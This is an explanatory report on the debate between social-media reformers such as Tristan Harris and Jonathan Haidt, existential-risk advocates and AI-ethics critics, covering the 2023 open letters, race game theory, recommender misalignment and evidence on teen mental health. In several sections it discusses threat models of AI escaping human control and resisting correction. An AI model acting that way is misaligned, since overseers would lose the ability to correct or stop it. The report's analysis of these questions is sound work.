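# Social-technology harms and existential risk from AI: the positions in the debate

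## The four positions and how they formed

Campaigners who became known for criticising social media now take part in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), and some warn that AI could lead to human extinction. Other researchers reject that warning. Some think the damage AI already does should take priority, while others think the evidence for large harm from social media or AI is weaker than the warnings suggest. The dispute became public in the spring of 2023, though most of the parties had been making their case for years.

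Social-technology harms are the harms that people attribute to the design and business model of social media, phones and similar products. The usual examples are compulsive use, poor mental health and political polarization. Many of the complaints start with the recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will respond to. A video app, for example, records which clips a woman finishes and which she skips, uses that record to estimate how long she would watch each of thousands of other clips, and puts the clips with the highest estimates at the top. The company judges the result by engagement, meaning measurable user activity such as clicks, shares and time spent, without measuring whether she wanted to stop watching sooner.

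AI researchers call that sort of gap misalignment, and they use the word for much larger worries too. It means a gap between what a system's design or training optimizes for and what its users, makers or society want from it. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that the word can be a euphemism, since a biased decision about someone's job application sounds milder when it is called a "misalignment". They also object that it hides two questions: whose wishes count, and whether those wishes are what people say, what they do or what is good for them. The second question matters for the woman with the video app, because her clicks and her wish to be asleep are both preferences of a kind.

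Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But according to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics often use "existential" for anything that threatens the existence of a particular person or community, so two speakers can agree that AI is an existential threat and mean different things.

### Who holds what

Technology-harm reformers fear that social technologies built to hold attention are damaging people's minds and their politics. They want companies to redesign these products or governments to regulate them. The group includes Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two of the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a charity in San Francisco, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

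Existential-risk advocates hold that advanced AI poses an existential risk large enough to be a priority now. They fear a system more capable than people that pursues goals people did not intend and can no longer correct. The best-known advocates are the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Present-harm critics, many of them in the field of AI ethics, want attention on the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They include the linguist Emily Bender; the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team; and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Whittaker's dismissal of existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

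Less alarmed researchers find the evidence for large harm weaker than the warnings suggest. Some study phones and social media. Others study AI, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the 2023 dispute, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks doubts that the danger would be sudden and expects people to see it coming and have time to change course, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report in Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*.

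### From a Google presentation to two open letters

In 2013, while working as a design ethicist at Google, Harris wrote a presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", in which he warned that technology platforms had enormous power over people's attention and urged companies to take responsibility for it. The presentation spread widely. He left Google in December 2015, and in 2017 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that checking his phone was like playing a slot machine. In this comparison, the phone's rewards, such as messages and likes, come at unpredictable moments, and the unpredictability helps to form the habit.

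Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. The same year, Mark Zuckerberg announced a major change to Facebook so that time on the site would be "time well spent", a phrase Harris had been using in public since 2014. In 2020 Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that featured all three founders, and 38 million households watched it in its first month. The complaint in those years was about products that people already used.

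Meanwhile, the other sides in the later debate were developing their own literatures. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces work on existential risk from AI to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines that did not yet exist, and to a 2016 paper that turned some of their worries into technical research problems. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. AI ethics researchers tested products already on sale. In 2018, for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published measurements of how the accuracy of commercial gender-classification software differed between groups of people.

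These histories converged in March 2023. Harris and Raskin had just extended their case from social media to AI in a talk, "The AI Dilemma". On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. They gave their reasons as questions, asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk "loss of control of our civilization". In this debate, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

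Harris and Raskin signed the open letter, as did Jeff Orlowski-Yang, who directed *The Social Dilemma*. Bengio and Russell also signed, along with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to existential risk from AI. The technology analysts at OODA Loop named Harris first in the title of *In an Open Letter, Tristan Harris, et. al. Call for a Pause*. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's own count.

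Some of the angriest replies came from people who also work on the dangers of AI. As Bristow and colleagues summarize it, they argued that the signatories had focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Yet to support the claim that research had shown "profound risks to society and humanity", the drafters cited both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models whose first two authors, Bender and Gebru, were critics of present harm.

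The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The March letter does not contain the word "extinction", so the statement narrowed the subject.

Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed the new one, most notably Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had criticized the first for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. No leader from Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

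The presence of company heads on the list quickly drew suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ran the same day with a question in its headline about whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Others objected that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had tried to preempt that objection in the press release by naming misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks people were already grappling with.

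### Two questions that come apart

Harris and Raskin worry about both social media and AI, but either worry could be right without the other, and arguing from one to the other takes further premises. Whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed is a question about existing products and their users, which researchers can measure. Whether a future AI system could escape human control depends on that system's capabilities and goals. A person could accept the gloomiest findings about phones and still think that language models will never be able to take over anything, or could think phones mostly harmless and superintelligent machines lethal.

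The grid below separates the two questions. The AI columns are specifically about existential risk because "alarmed about AI" would also include Gebru and Whittaker, who are very alarmed but reject the extinction story. Each person's place in the grid is based only on their own words, work or signatures.

| | Alarmed about existential risk from AI | Not alarmed about existential risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
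| Alarmed about social media | Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin, Jeff Orlowski-Yang | Bruce Schneier, Nathan Sanders |
| Not alarmed about social media | No clear statement in the 2023 letters or the replies to them | No clear statement in the 2023 letters or the replies to them |

The top left cell is based on signatures to the pause letter, which are imprecise evidence of what a person believes. Someone could have signed out of concern about propaganda or jobs while caring little about nonhuman minds. Still, the letter that all three signed explicitly mentions loss of control.

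Schneier and Sanders are in the top right because they say they share the concerns of people who point to social media companies' failure to control hate speech, but call the hype about existential risk "a misguided bet with our future". They are near the line because they add that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand.

The bottom row is empty because the 2023 documents were about AI, and a signatory's silence about social media doesn't show that they thought it harmless. Hinton's position on AI is clear, but the May statement doesn't show which row he belongs in. LeCun's work for the company that owns Facebook and Instagram is not enough evidence to place him in the bottom right. That position is coherent, and the researchers most likely to hold it are those who study screen use and find small effects, but few of them would have had occasion to publish a view on extinction.

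### Maps of the field

Most writers describe a simpler division into two sides, AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, gives a careful version in which the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. In his account, safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics researchers concentrate on bias, deepfakes, privacy, energy use and other problems of present systems. He wants to drop the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect AI to be able to rival humanity for control within years.

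Häggström adds a third pole, accelerationism, to AI ethics and AI safety, and places LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen there. Accelerationists mainly fear that excessive caution and regulation will slow or stop the benefits of AI. Häggström finds that people have proposed every possible pairing of two poles against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, argued together against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that existential risk from AI is not real. Häggström himself would ally ethics with safety against the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with acceleration against ethics, arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements and both would welcome superintelligence once they thought it safe.

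If all three pairings make sense to somebody, the positions in the field can't be ordered along a single line. Häggström is also a party to the dispute. He says his heart is on the safety side, and he signed the pause letter. He speculates that AI ethicists dismiss existential risk partly out of habit and partly out of political ideology, and that safety advocates may have made things worse by appealing to far-future generations, which can make the matter sound less urgent. Given his allegiance, that speculation deserves some caution, but the pairings are easy to check.

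The essay on Schneier on Security also has three factions, but different ones. "Doomsayers" such as Hinton and Bengio fear extinction. "Reformers" such as Buolamwini and the writer Cathy O'Neil fight injustices that AI already encodes, so they are present-harm critics, not reformers in Harris and Haidt's sense. "Warriors" speak of national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders place Altman, Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in this group.

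Schneier and Sanders's scheme fits some real people poorly. Altman signed the extinction statement, so his declared belief makes him a doomsayer, but they place him among the warriors because they sort people by interest as well as by belief. Harris would be a reformer for his work on social media and a doomsayer for his signature. Brooks, whom they quote with approval, belongs to no faction, because the scheme has no category for a researcher who simply finds the danger overstated. The scheme does account for financial interests, which Häggström's mostly leaves out. Schneier and Sanders point out that rules against terrorists and criminals, of the kind Altman and Zuckerberg were asking for, would be expensive to comply with and would favour the companies already in the lead.

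Bristow and colleagues think that dividing people into camps is itself a mistake. They describe the two stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment, at length in order to argue against them. People disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether open-source models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, among other things, and a person's answer to one question does not determine their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues list identities that fit neither stereotype, including security professionals, open-source developers and people from the "majority world" outside the rich countries. They worry that the stereotypes will become accurate once people sort themselves into two hostile blocs.

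They do concede one fundamental difference. Those close to the Alignment stereotype generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while those close to the Ethics stereotype think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Disputes over urgency, money and good faith mostly follow from that difference. It seems right to emphasize it, which is why this report defines the four positions above by what people claim and not by which conferences they attend. One weakness of the paper is that it omits some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every grievance it reports.

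To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. They scored each paper by its keywords, from 0 (only ethics terms) to 1 (only safety terms). They report that 83.1% of co-author ties stay within one camp, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers scored between 0 and 1 and counted as mixed.

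The conflict between the two figures seems to arise because the 83.1% calculation either dropped the mixed authors, about half of the total, or assigned each of them to one side. The paper reports that 73.5% of ties involving a safety researcher go to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. If 100 ties cross between the camps, those shares imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 ties within a camp, which is 83.1% and leaves no separate place for ties to mixed authors. The 51% is also uncertain, because a single ethics keyword in a single safety paper is enough to make its author mixed. By a better measure in the paper, the gap between the communities is modest, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connecting within five co-author steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels fell at random.

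Roytburg and Miller call this gap a "schism", a word journalists had also used in 2023. Bender objected to it that July, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted. A schism, she argued, is a break in something that was once whole, and nobody had shown that people with "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue" and people who document actual harms were ever one group. She also thought the framing obscured the research on those harms.

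She appears to be right about the history. Roytburg and Miller themselves give the two fields separate ancestors, and Bristow and colleagues say that the communities came out of different disciplines and have often barely dealt with each other. A co-authorship network that begins in 2020 cannot show whether the fields were united before then. The labels have shifted even within one community. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher recalls a colleague who claimed to do "just" alignment and none of "that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

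## The argument from social media to AI

Harris and Raskin set out the premises of their argument from social media to AI in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave to officials, journalists and technologists in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, dates the talk to 9 March 2023, just before OpenAI released GPT-4, and counts 3.6 million views since (*The AI Dilemma*). They call the first three premises below their rules of technology. The other three are spread through the rest of the hour-long talk, in the transcript published by The Singju Post.

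1. People who invent a new technology create new responsibilities, which existing law doesn't cover.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single racer can prevent that.
4. Social media, or "curation AI", was humanity's first contact with AI, and humanity lost.
5. Generative models, or "creation AI", are a second contact, with the same kind of race and a more powerful technology.
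6. Once a society depends on a technology it can hardly change it, so the time to act is before then.

They concluded that companies should slow down the public release of large language models, but said explicitly that they did not want to stop research.

Few people would dispute that new technologies create new responsibilities. Raskin gives the example of privacy. He says nobody needed a legal right to it until cameras were mass-produced, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one almost from scratch.

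Raskin calls recommender systems "curation AI" and models that produce new text, pictures and voices "creation AI". Harris blamed curation AI for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy, though the evidence varies a great deal from one harm to the next. He and Raskin used demonstrations to make their case about creation AI. Software could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, so a stranger could call a child, record a few words, and then call the parents in the child's voice to ask for a social security number. Raskin also pasted code from an email server into a GPT model, asked it for vulnerabilities, and got a working program to exploit one.

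Harris saw the matter as urgent because people were adopting AI so quickly. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, he said, while ChatGPT took two months. He thought social media had become hard to regulate because children's social lives, journalism, elections and part of the economy now depended on it.

Harris complicated the analogy when he said that the new models were not "even optimizing for anything particularly". In his account, social media did harm because a system pursued engagement too well, whereas language models would do harm by giving scammers, hackers and propagandists new abilities. The two cases are alike in that each company has to release quickly or lose ground to a rival. The argument in 2023 was therefore mainly about competition and only loosely about machines with the wrong goals.

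The talk also did not argue that AI could cause human extinction. Harris told the audience that the "AGI apocalypse" was not their subject (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks). Raskin explained the phrase as a scenario in which AI becomes smarter than humans, starts to improve itself and grants a wish in a lethal way, such as making someone the richest person alive by killing everybody else. He called this a real concern but set it aside. Harris added that he was not claiming the models had goals of their own. Yet they opened with a disputed survey figure on human extinction and compared AI to a plane whose own engineers fear a crash. A listener could easily have left thinking that the talk had argued that AI could cause extinction, though none of its premises supports that conclusion.

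### Why a race might end badly

Harris and Raskin did not set out the game theory behind their race premise in the talk, but a standard model fits it. Suppose two companies each have a new AI model and can either test it for a year or release it now. The numbers below are invented payoffs to one of the companies.

| What the two companies do | Ordinary race | Race in which any release costs everyone 10 |
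|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 | 3 |
| This company releases, its rival tests | 4 | −6 |
| This company tests, its rival releases | 0 | −10 |
| Both release | 1 | −9 |

In the ordinary race, releasing gives a company a better result whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases). Both companies therefore release and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is why Harris can describe companies as caught in a race they would not have chosen.

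The right-hand column is closer to what Tristan Harris says now. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. With a shared cost of 10, a company whose rival is testing should test too (3 against −6), but a company that expects its rival to release anyway still does slightly better by releasing (−9 against −10). To hold back, each company must therefore believe that the others will hold back, as well as know about the danger. Harris made a similar point in an April 2026 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He argued that executives who think AI is inevitable can excuse themselves for building it, on the grounds that somebody else would have built it anyway.

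The argument is weakest in its assumption about the payoffs of a race. Harris and Raskin stated as a rule that uncoordinated races end in tragedy, but companies also race to make cheaper batteries and faster chips, and those races aren't generally considered tragedies. A race turns out badly when much of the damage falls on people outside it, or when the racers themselves can't survive a mistake. Anyone making the argument needs to show separately that AI meets one of these conditions. Harris and Raskin's own comparison with nuclear weapons is fairly encouraging, as they intended. They pointed out that only nine countries have the weapons and that governments signed test-ban treaties.

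### What a feed shares with a misaligned AI

By March 2026 Harris was describing social media as a "baby AI" that was misaligned with young people's mental health and with democracy. He used the phrase in an interview with Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on energy and society (The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026).

Suppose post A has a 30% chance of a click, and people who click on it later rate it −1. Post B has a 20% chance of a click, and people who click on it later rate it +2. An engagement ranker, which sorts posts by the chance of a click, puts A first. If the company shows A to 1,000 people, it gets 300 clicks and a total rating of −300. If it shows them B instead, it gets 200 clicks and a total rating of +400. By showing A, the company gains 100 clicks but lowers the total rating by 700 points, even if nobody there intends to show users posts they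 value less.

This is misalignment in the sense AI researchers use, and better technology can widen the gap between clicks and ratings. If the company improves its software enough to find post C, which has a 50% chance of a click and a rating of −5, C goes to the top and users are worse off than before.

But the ranker lacks the two features that existential-risk advocates worry about most, general capability and resistance to correction. It can order posts, but it can't write a program, earn money or make a plan. Nor does it resist when an engineer changes how it scores posts. Suppose the new score is the chance of a click plus *w* times the expected rating per showing. Post A now scores 0.3 − 0.3*w* and post B scores 0.2 + 0.4*w*, so B goes first when *w* is above 1/7. The engineer edits one number and the software sorts by the new formula. If the edit never happens, it is because managers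 with revenue targets refused it. Existential-risk advocates fear a system that could foresee the edit and prevent it.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Real feeds have this gap too, though it is less clear-cut than in the example. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured it on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered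 questions about the two political sides.

Comparing a feed with the chronological one controls for whom the user has chosen to follow. Without that comparison, a feed full of angry posts might only mean that the user follows angry people.

Compared with that baseline, the algorithm selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), or almost half the amount by which scores typically vary. The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, readers felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side. Most of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance held up. However, they had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, and readers reported more of all four emotions.

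The finding about what users wanted supports Harris less. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD less than the chronological ones, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 SD. Post A beating post B is therefore a fair picture of political content on Twitter in 2023 but a poor one of the feed as a whole.

Ranking by stated preference also has problems. Milli and colleagues assembled a third feed from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more of what users already agreed with. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users after Twitter became X and traced the mismatch between feeds and values to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, the conflict is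 partly within the user, and a company can't remove it just by finding a better ranking formula.

Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions immediately after reading, so their results cannot show whether months of such a feed make anyone more hostile.

### Do recommenders change what people want?

Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a system rewarded for clicks can learn what people like, and can also get more clicks by changing people so that they become easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. If he is right, this would make recommender systems more like the AI that worries him.

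A hypothetical man clicks on 20% of gardening posts and 10% of political ones, but after seeing ten political posts he clicks on 40% of any further ones. A ranker that maximizes only the chance of the next click will never show him politics. A ranker that maximizes clicks over the next 30 posts will show him politics from the start, because that yields 9 expected clicks (10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4), while gardening yields 6 (30 × 0.2). Neither ranker has any concept of manipulation, but the second changes the man's taste because doing so leads to more clicks over its longer horizon.

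*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) develops the same idea, arguing that training over a long horizon gives a recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, and that designers should estimate such shifts before deployment. In simulated experiments, the paper's model could estimate how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender. Simulation is a good way to show that the incentive exists, but it can't measure how far real people's preferences shift.

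It is also unclear whether commercial systems have a long enough horizon. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, such as a reply or a retweet, and TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. These are predictions about the next response, as in the short-sighted ranker. However, companies also test whole ranking algorithms against each other to find which ones bring users back, so their staff may be doing the long-run selection that the software doesn't do.

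The evidence on extremism mostly counts against Russell's suggestion. Researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels, a claim Harris repeated in the talk. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so they may already have wanted the content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises a study by Twitter staff and academics, who assigned about two million users to a chronological feed or left them with the algorithm. The algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified users in extreme groups. Neither line of research measured changes in preferences over time, so Russell's claim has not been refuted, but it has little support.

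*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) provides better evidence that the order of posts can change people's political attitudes. Researchers recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit between July and October 2024 and had them install a browser extension that changed their feeds. Four of the five alternative rankers were meant to reduce polarization, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers found a statistically significant reduction in polarization, as well as significant effects on positive experiences and time spent. The experiment doesn't show that a commercial system has learned to change attitudes in order to win clicks, and nobody seems to have tested that claim on real users.

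### From slower releases to loss of control

Harris did not always think AI was dangerous. In the April 2026 conversation, he recalled going to a conference in about 2015 on effective altruism, a movement that gives priority to existential risk. The attendees' interest in AI frustrated him because he thought they were ignoring a runaway AI that already existed, social media. He now says he was "really wrong" about AI. By his account, the turning point was January 2023, when friends inside AI companies called to warn him and Raskin about a large jump in capabilities and an out-of-control race. The two interviewed about a hundred people in the field, turned the results into the talk, and then moved the Center's work to AI.

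In the talk, Harris argued for slowing releases, not research, but the pause letter that he and Raskin signed the same month also covered training. He was soon talking about extinction as well. In a 2023 interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, he said that he would not have accepted an AI cure for his mother's cancer if it meant the extinction of the world a year later. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, quotes the passage as evidence of how extreme he is. Most people would presumably give the same answer to this hypothetical, but it does show that he no longer kept the "AGI apocalypse" separate from his own argument.

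In 2026 he treats loss of control as one of several dangers, along with mass unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. He told Hagens that AI systems could become better than people at military strategy, hacking and making money, and then act in ways that people neither understand nor control. He told Sam Harris that governments should outlaw closed-loop recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly runs experiments and rewrites itself without human involvement, and should jail anyone who does it. In September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he distinguished, in an NBC interview, controllable "tool" AI from autonomous systems that would be dangerous whichever country built them first, as The Indian Express (2026) reported.

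Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked Harris for a probability. In the exchange that Shapira published, Harris says he thinks we are headed for "the bad future" unless we change course, and he puts the chance at more than 50%. That figure is conditional on nothing changing, and it covers more than extinction, because the bad future he describes elsewhere includes one in which everybody survives but a few companies own most of the wealth and ordinary people have lost their political power. In the same conversation, he says pausing AI is becoming a legitimate idea and should no longer seem extreme.

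The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. One of its directors, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father when he began it, and he asks researchers and executives whether this is a terrible time to have a child. He starts with the people who fear AI, then turns to the optimists and finally to the race between companies. Harris appears in the film. According to Weiss-Blatt, he also approached the producers after the release of ChatGPT, and they decided to make a film about AI after watching "The AI Dilemma".

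Harris hopes the film will work like *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. He says people already knew about nuclear weapons, but the drama made them face the consequences together. He wants AI's dangers to become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them and knows that everyone else does too. That makes sense as a response to a race in which each company holds back only if it expects the others to.

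### Haidt's route

Jonathan Haidt also moved from social media to AI, by a different route. In 2023 he and Eric Schmidt wrote *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* for *The Atlantic*. The essay opens with a chatbot's fantasies about stealing nuclear launch codes, but the danger named in its title was that AI would worsen a product people already used.

Haidt became famous for arguing that phones and social media had made girls anxious and depressed. He made a broader argument in a March 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the university describes in *Personal tech, social media, and the "decline of humanity"* (2026). He said that people's loss of the ability to pay attention was a bigger problem, because it affects most adults too. He also said that people around the world were becoming less intelligent, less happy and less competent, and that AI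 would accelerate "the decline of humanity". He blamed technology companies for taking over childhood, and he expects AI to be corrosive both intellectually and psychologically.

Haidt's argument in the lecture about "the decline of humanity" rests on AI continuing to do to minds what he believes phones have already done. Although the phrase sounds like existential risk, the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or loss of control. He also thinks people can still reverse the damage, whereas an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. His remedies fit that view: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more independent play for children.

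Haidt argues more directly from social media to AI than Harris does, and his argument depends more on the evidence about social media. If phones turn out to have done little harm to attention or mental health, most of Haidt's case against AI would fail, but Harris could still cite what AI agents do.

### Objections, and the reply about incentives

One objection to this argument is that people at the company chose the ranking objective, know what it is, and can change it. Twitter's users could even switch to a chronological feed. If AI goes wrong the way social media did, humans will stay in charge throughout and make choices that other humans dislike.

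Another objection is that the history is selective. Harris and Raskin treat social media as the first contact with AI, but banks had been using software to detect fraud, and email providers to filter spam, long before 2023. Those systems also learned from data and served enormous numbers of people, and few people would call them a defeat for humanity. Starting from the most disputed case makes a second defeat look more likely than a wider sample would. Harris also judges his own forecasts generously. He said in April 2026 that everything he and his colleagues had predicted about social media had happened, then softened this to being right about the direction. Raskin's prediction in the talk that 2024 would be "the last human election" is harder to assess, because he said it meant that whoever had more computing power would win.

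Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the most detailed early criticism, in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She argued that Harris and Raskin had reused the methods of their Netflix film by portraying the technology as godlike and monstrous and asserting as fact that it caused social problems that have many causes. She called this "Panic-as-a-Business" and said it distracted people from real issues such as deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity.

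Her point about causes is good. Harris said that a simple technology had been enough to "break humanity", but he offered no way to separate its effects from everything else that happened in the same years. She is less fair about extinction. She presents it as the monsters' possible final goal, based on Raskin's joke about an AI that learns to fish and then drives all the fish to extinction, and she does not mention that the speakers had set the AGI apocalypse aside. They also spend a good part of the talk on deepfakes and hacking, which she accuses them of obscuring.

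The charge about business concerns motive, so even if the charge were true, it would not make the argument wrong. Weiss-Blatt later reported that the Future of Life Institute had given Harris's Center $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk. She objects that *The AI Doc* nevertheless presents him as standing between the doomers and the accelerationists. Harris says he makes no money from the film. The grant is still relevant, because a viewer who takes him for a neutral observer will give his judgement too much weight.

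The journalist Steven Levy attended the talk and reported on it for *Wired* under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, itself a hostile piece, Levy compared the tone of *The Social Dilemma* to *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film notorious for exaggerating the dangers of cannabis. The Center lists his report, dated 10 March 2023, on its *Press & Media* page.

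Harris replies to most of this by saying that critics should look at companies' incentives instead. He often quotes the investor Charlie Munger, who said that if you show him the incentives he will show you the outcome. Companies competing for attention produced addictive feeds, and in Harris's view companies competing for dominance in AI will produce chatbots that encourage dependence, mass unemployment and systems nobody can control. Raskin makes a similar case about incentives in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*. On this view, an engineer's ability to raise *w* above 1/7 matters little, because a company that did so would lose clicks to one that didn't.

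This reply answers the objection about human owners fairly well, at least where the safer choice costs money. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives a reason to doubt that it always does, since its subtitle refers to less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". The reply also applies to hasty releases and to products that exploit lonely people, because both involve the same pressure.

Harris's argument from social media doesn't establish a risk of losing control of AI. Incentives can explain why a company would release a dangerous system, but they aren't evidence that anyone will be able to build a system capable of taking over, or that such a system would resist correction. For that he needs evidence about AI itself, as his own history suggests. In 2015 he already believed that social media was a runaway AI, but he still thought the effective altruists were worrying about the wrong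 thing, and he changed his mind when AI's capabilities changed.

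## What the evidence on social media shows

In claiming that humanity lost its first contact with AI, Harris and Raskin assume that social media did great harm. Two of the harms they list, poor mental health among adolescents and political polarization, have been studied enough to test that assumption.

Haidt has made the fullest case that social media harms mental health, most recently in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter he wrote with Zach Rausch for the World Happiness Report (2026). Haidt and Rausch separate two claims that people often confuse. They argue that social media isn't safe for adolescents who use it today. They also think that its spread in the early 2010s caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that soon followed, though they concede that their evidence makes this more plausible without proving it. The first-contact argument depends mainly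 on this historical claim, since a country can have an unsafe product on sale without having "lost" to it.

Haidt and Rausch say they are making the case for the prosecution, and they ask readers to judge it as a civil jury would, by what is more likely than not. A reader could conclude by that standard that social media harms teenagers and still not know how much.

### Haidt's case

Haidt's argument starts with timing. In the PISA surveys, which cover 15-year-olds around the world, life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Smartphones were spreading among teenagers at about the same time, but other things were changing too. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*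 (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) mentions economic conditions, anxiety about the climate, and greater awareness of mental illness, which leads doctors to diagnose it more often. Economic conditions and climate anxiety could explain why teenagers reported lower life satisfaction, but more frequent diagnosis can't.

Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. For girls the ratio was 2.65, slightly higher than the ratio for sleeping less than seven hours a night. These figures don't show whether depression or heavy social media use came first, since a depressed girl may sleep badly and spend longer on her phone.

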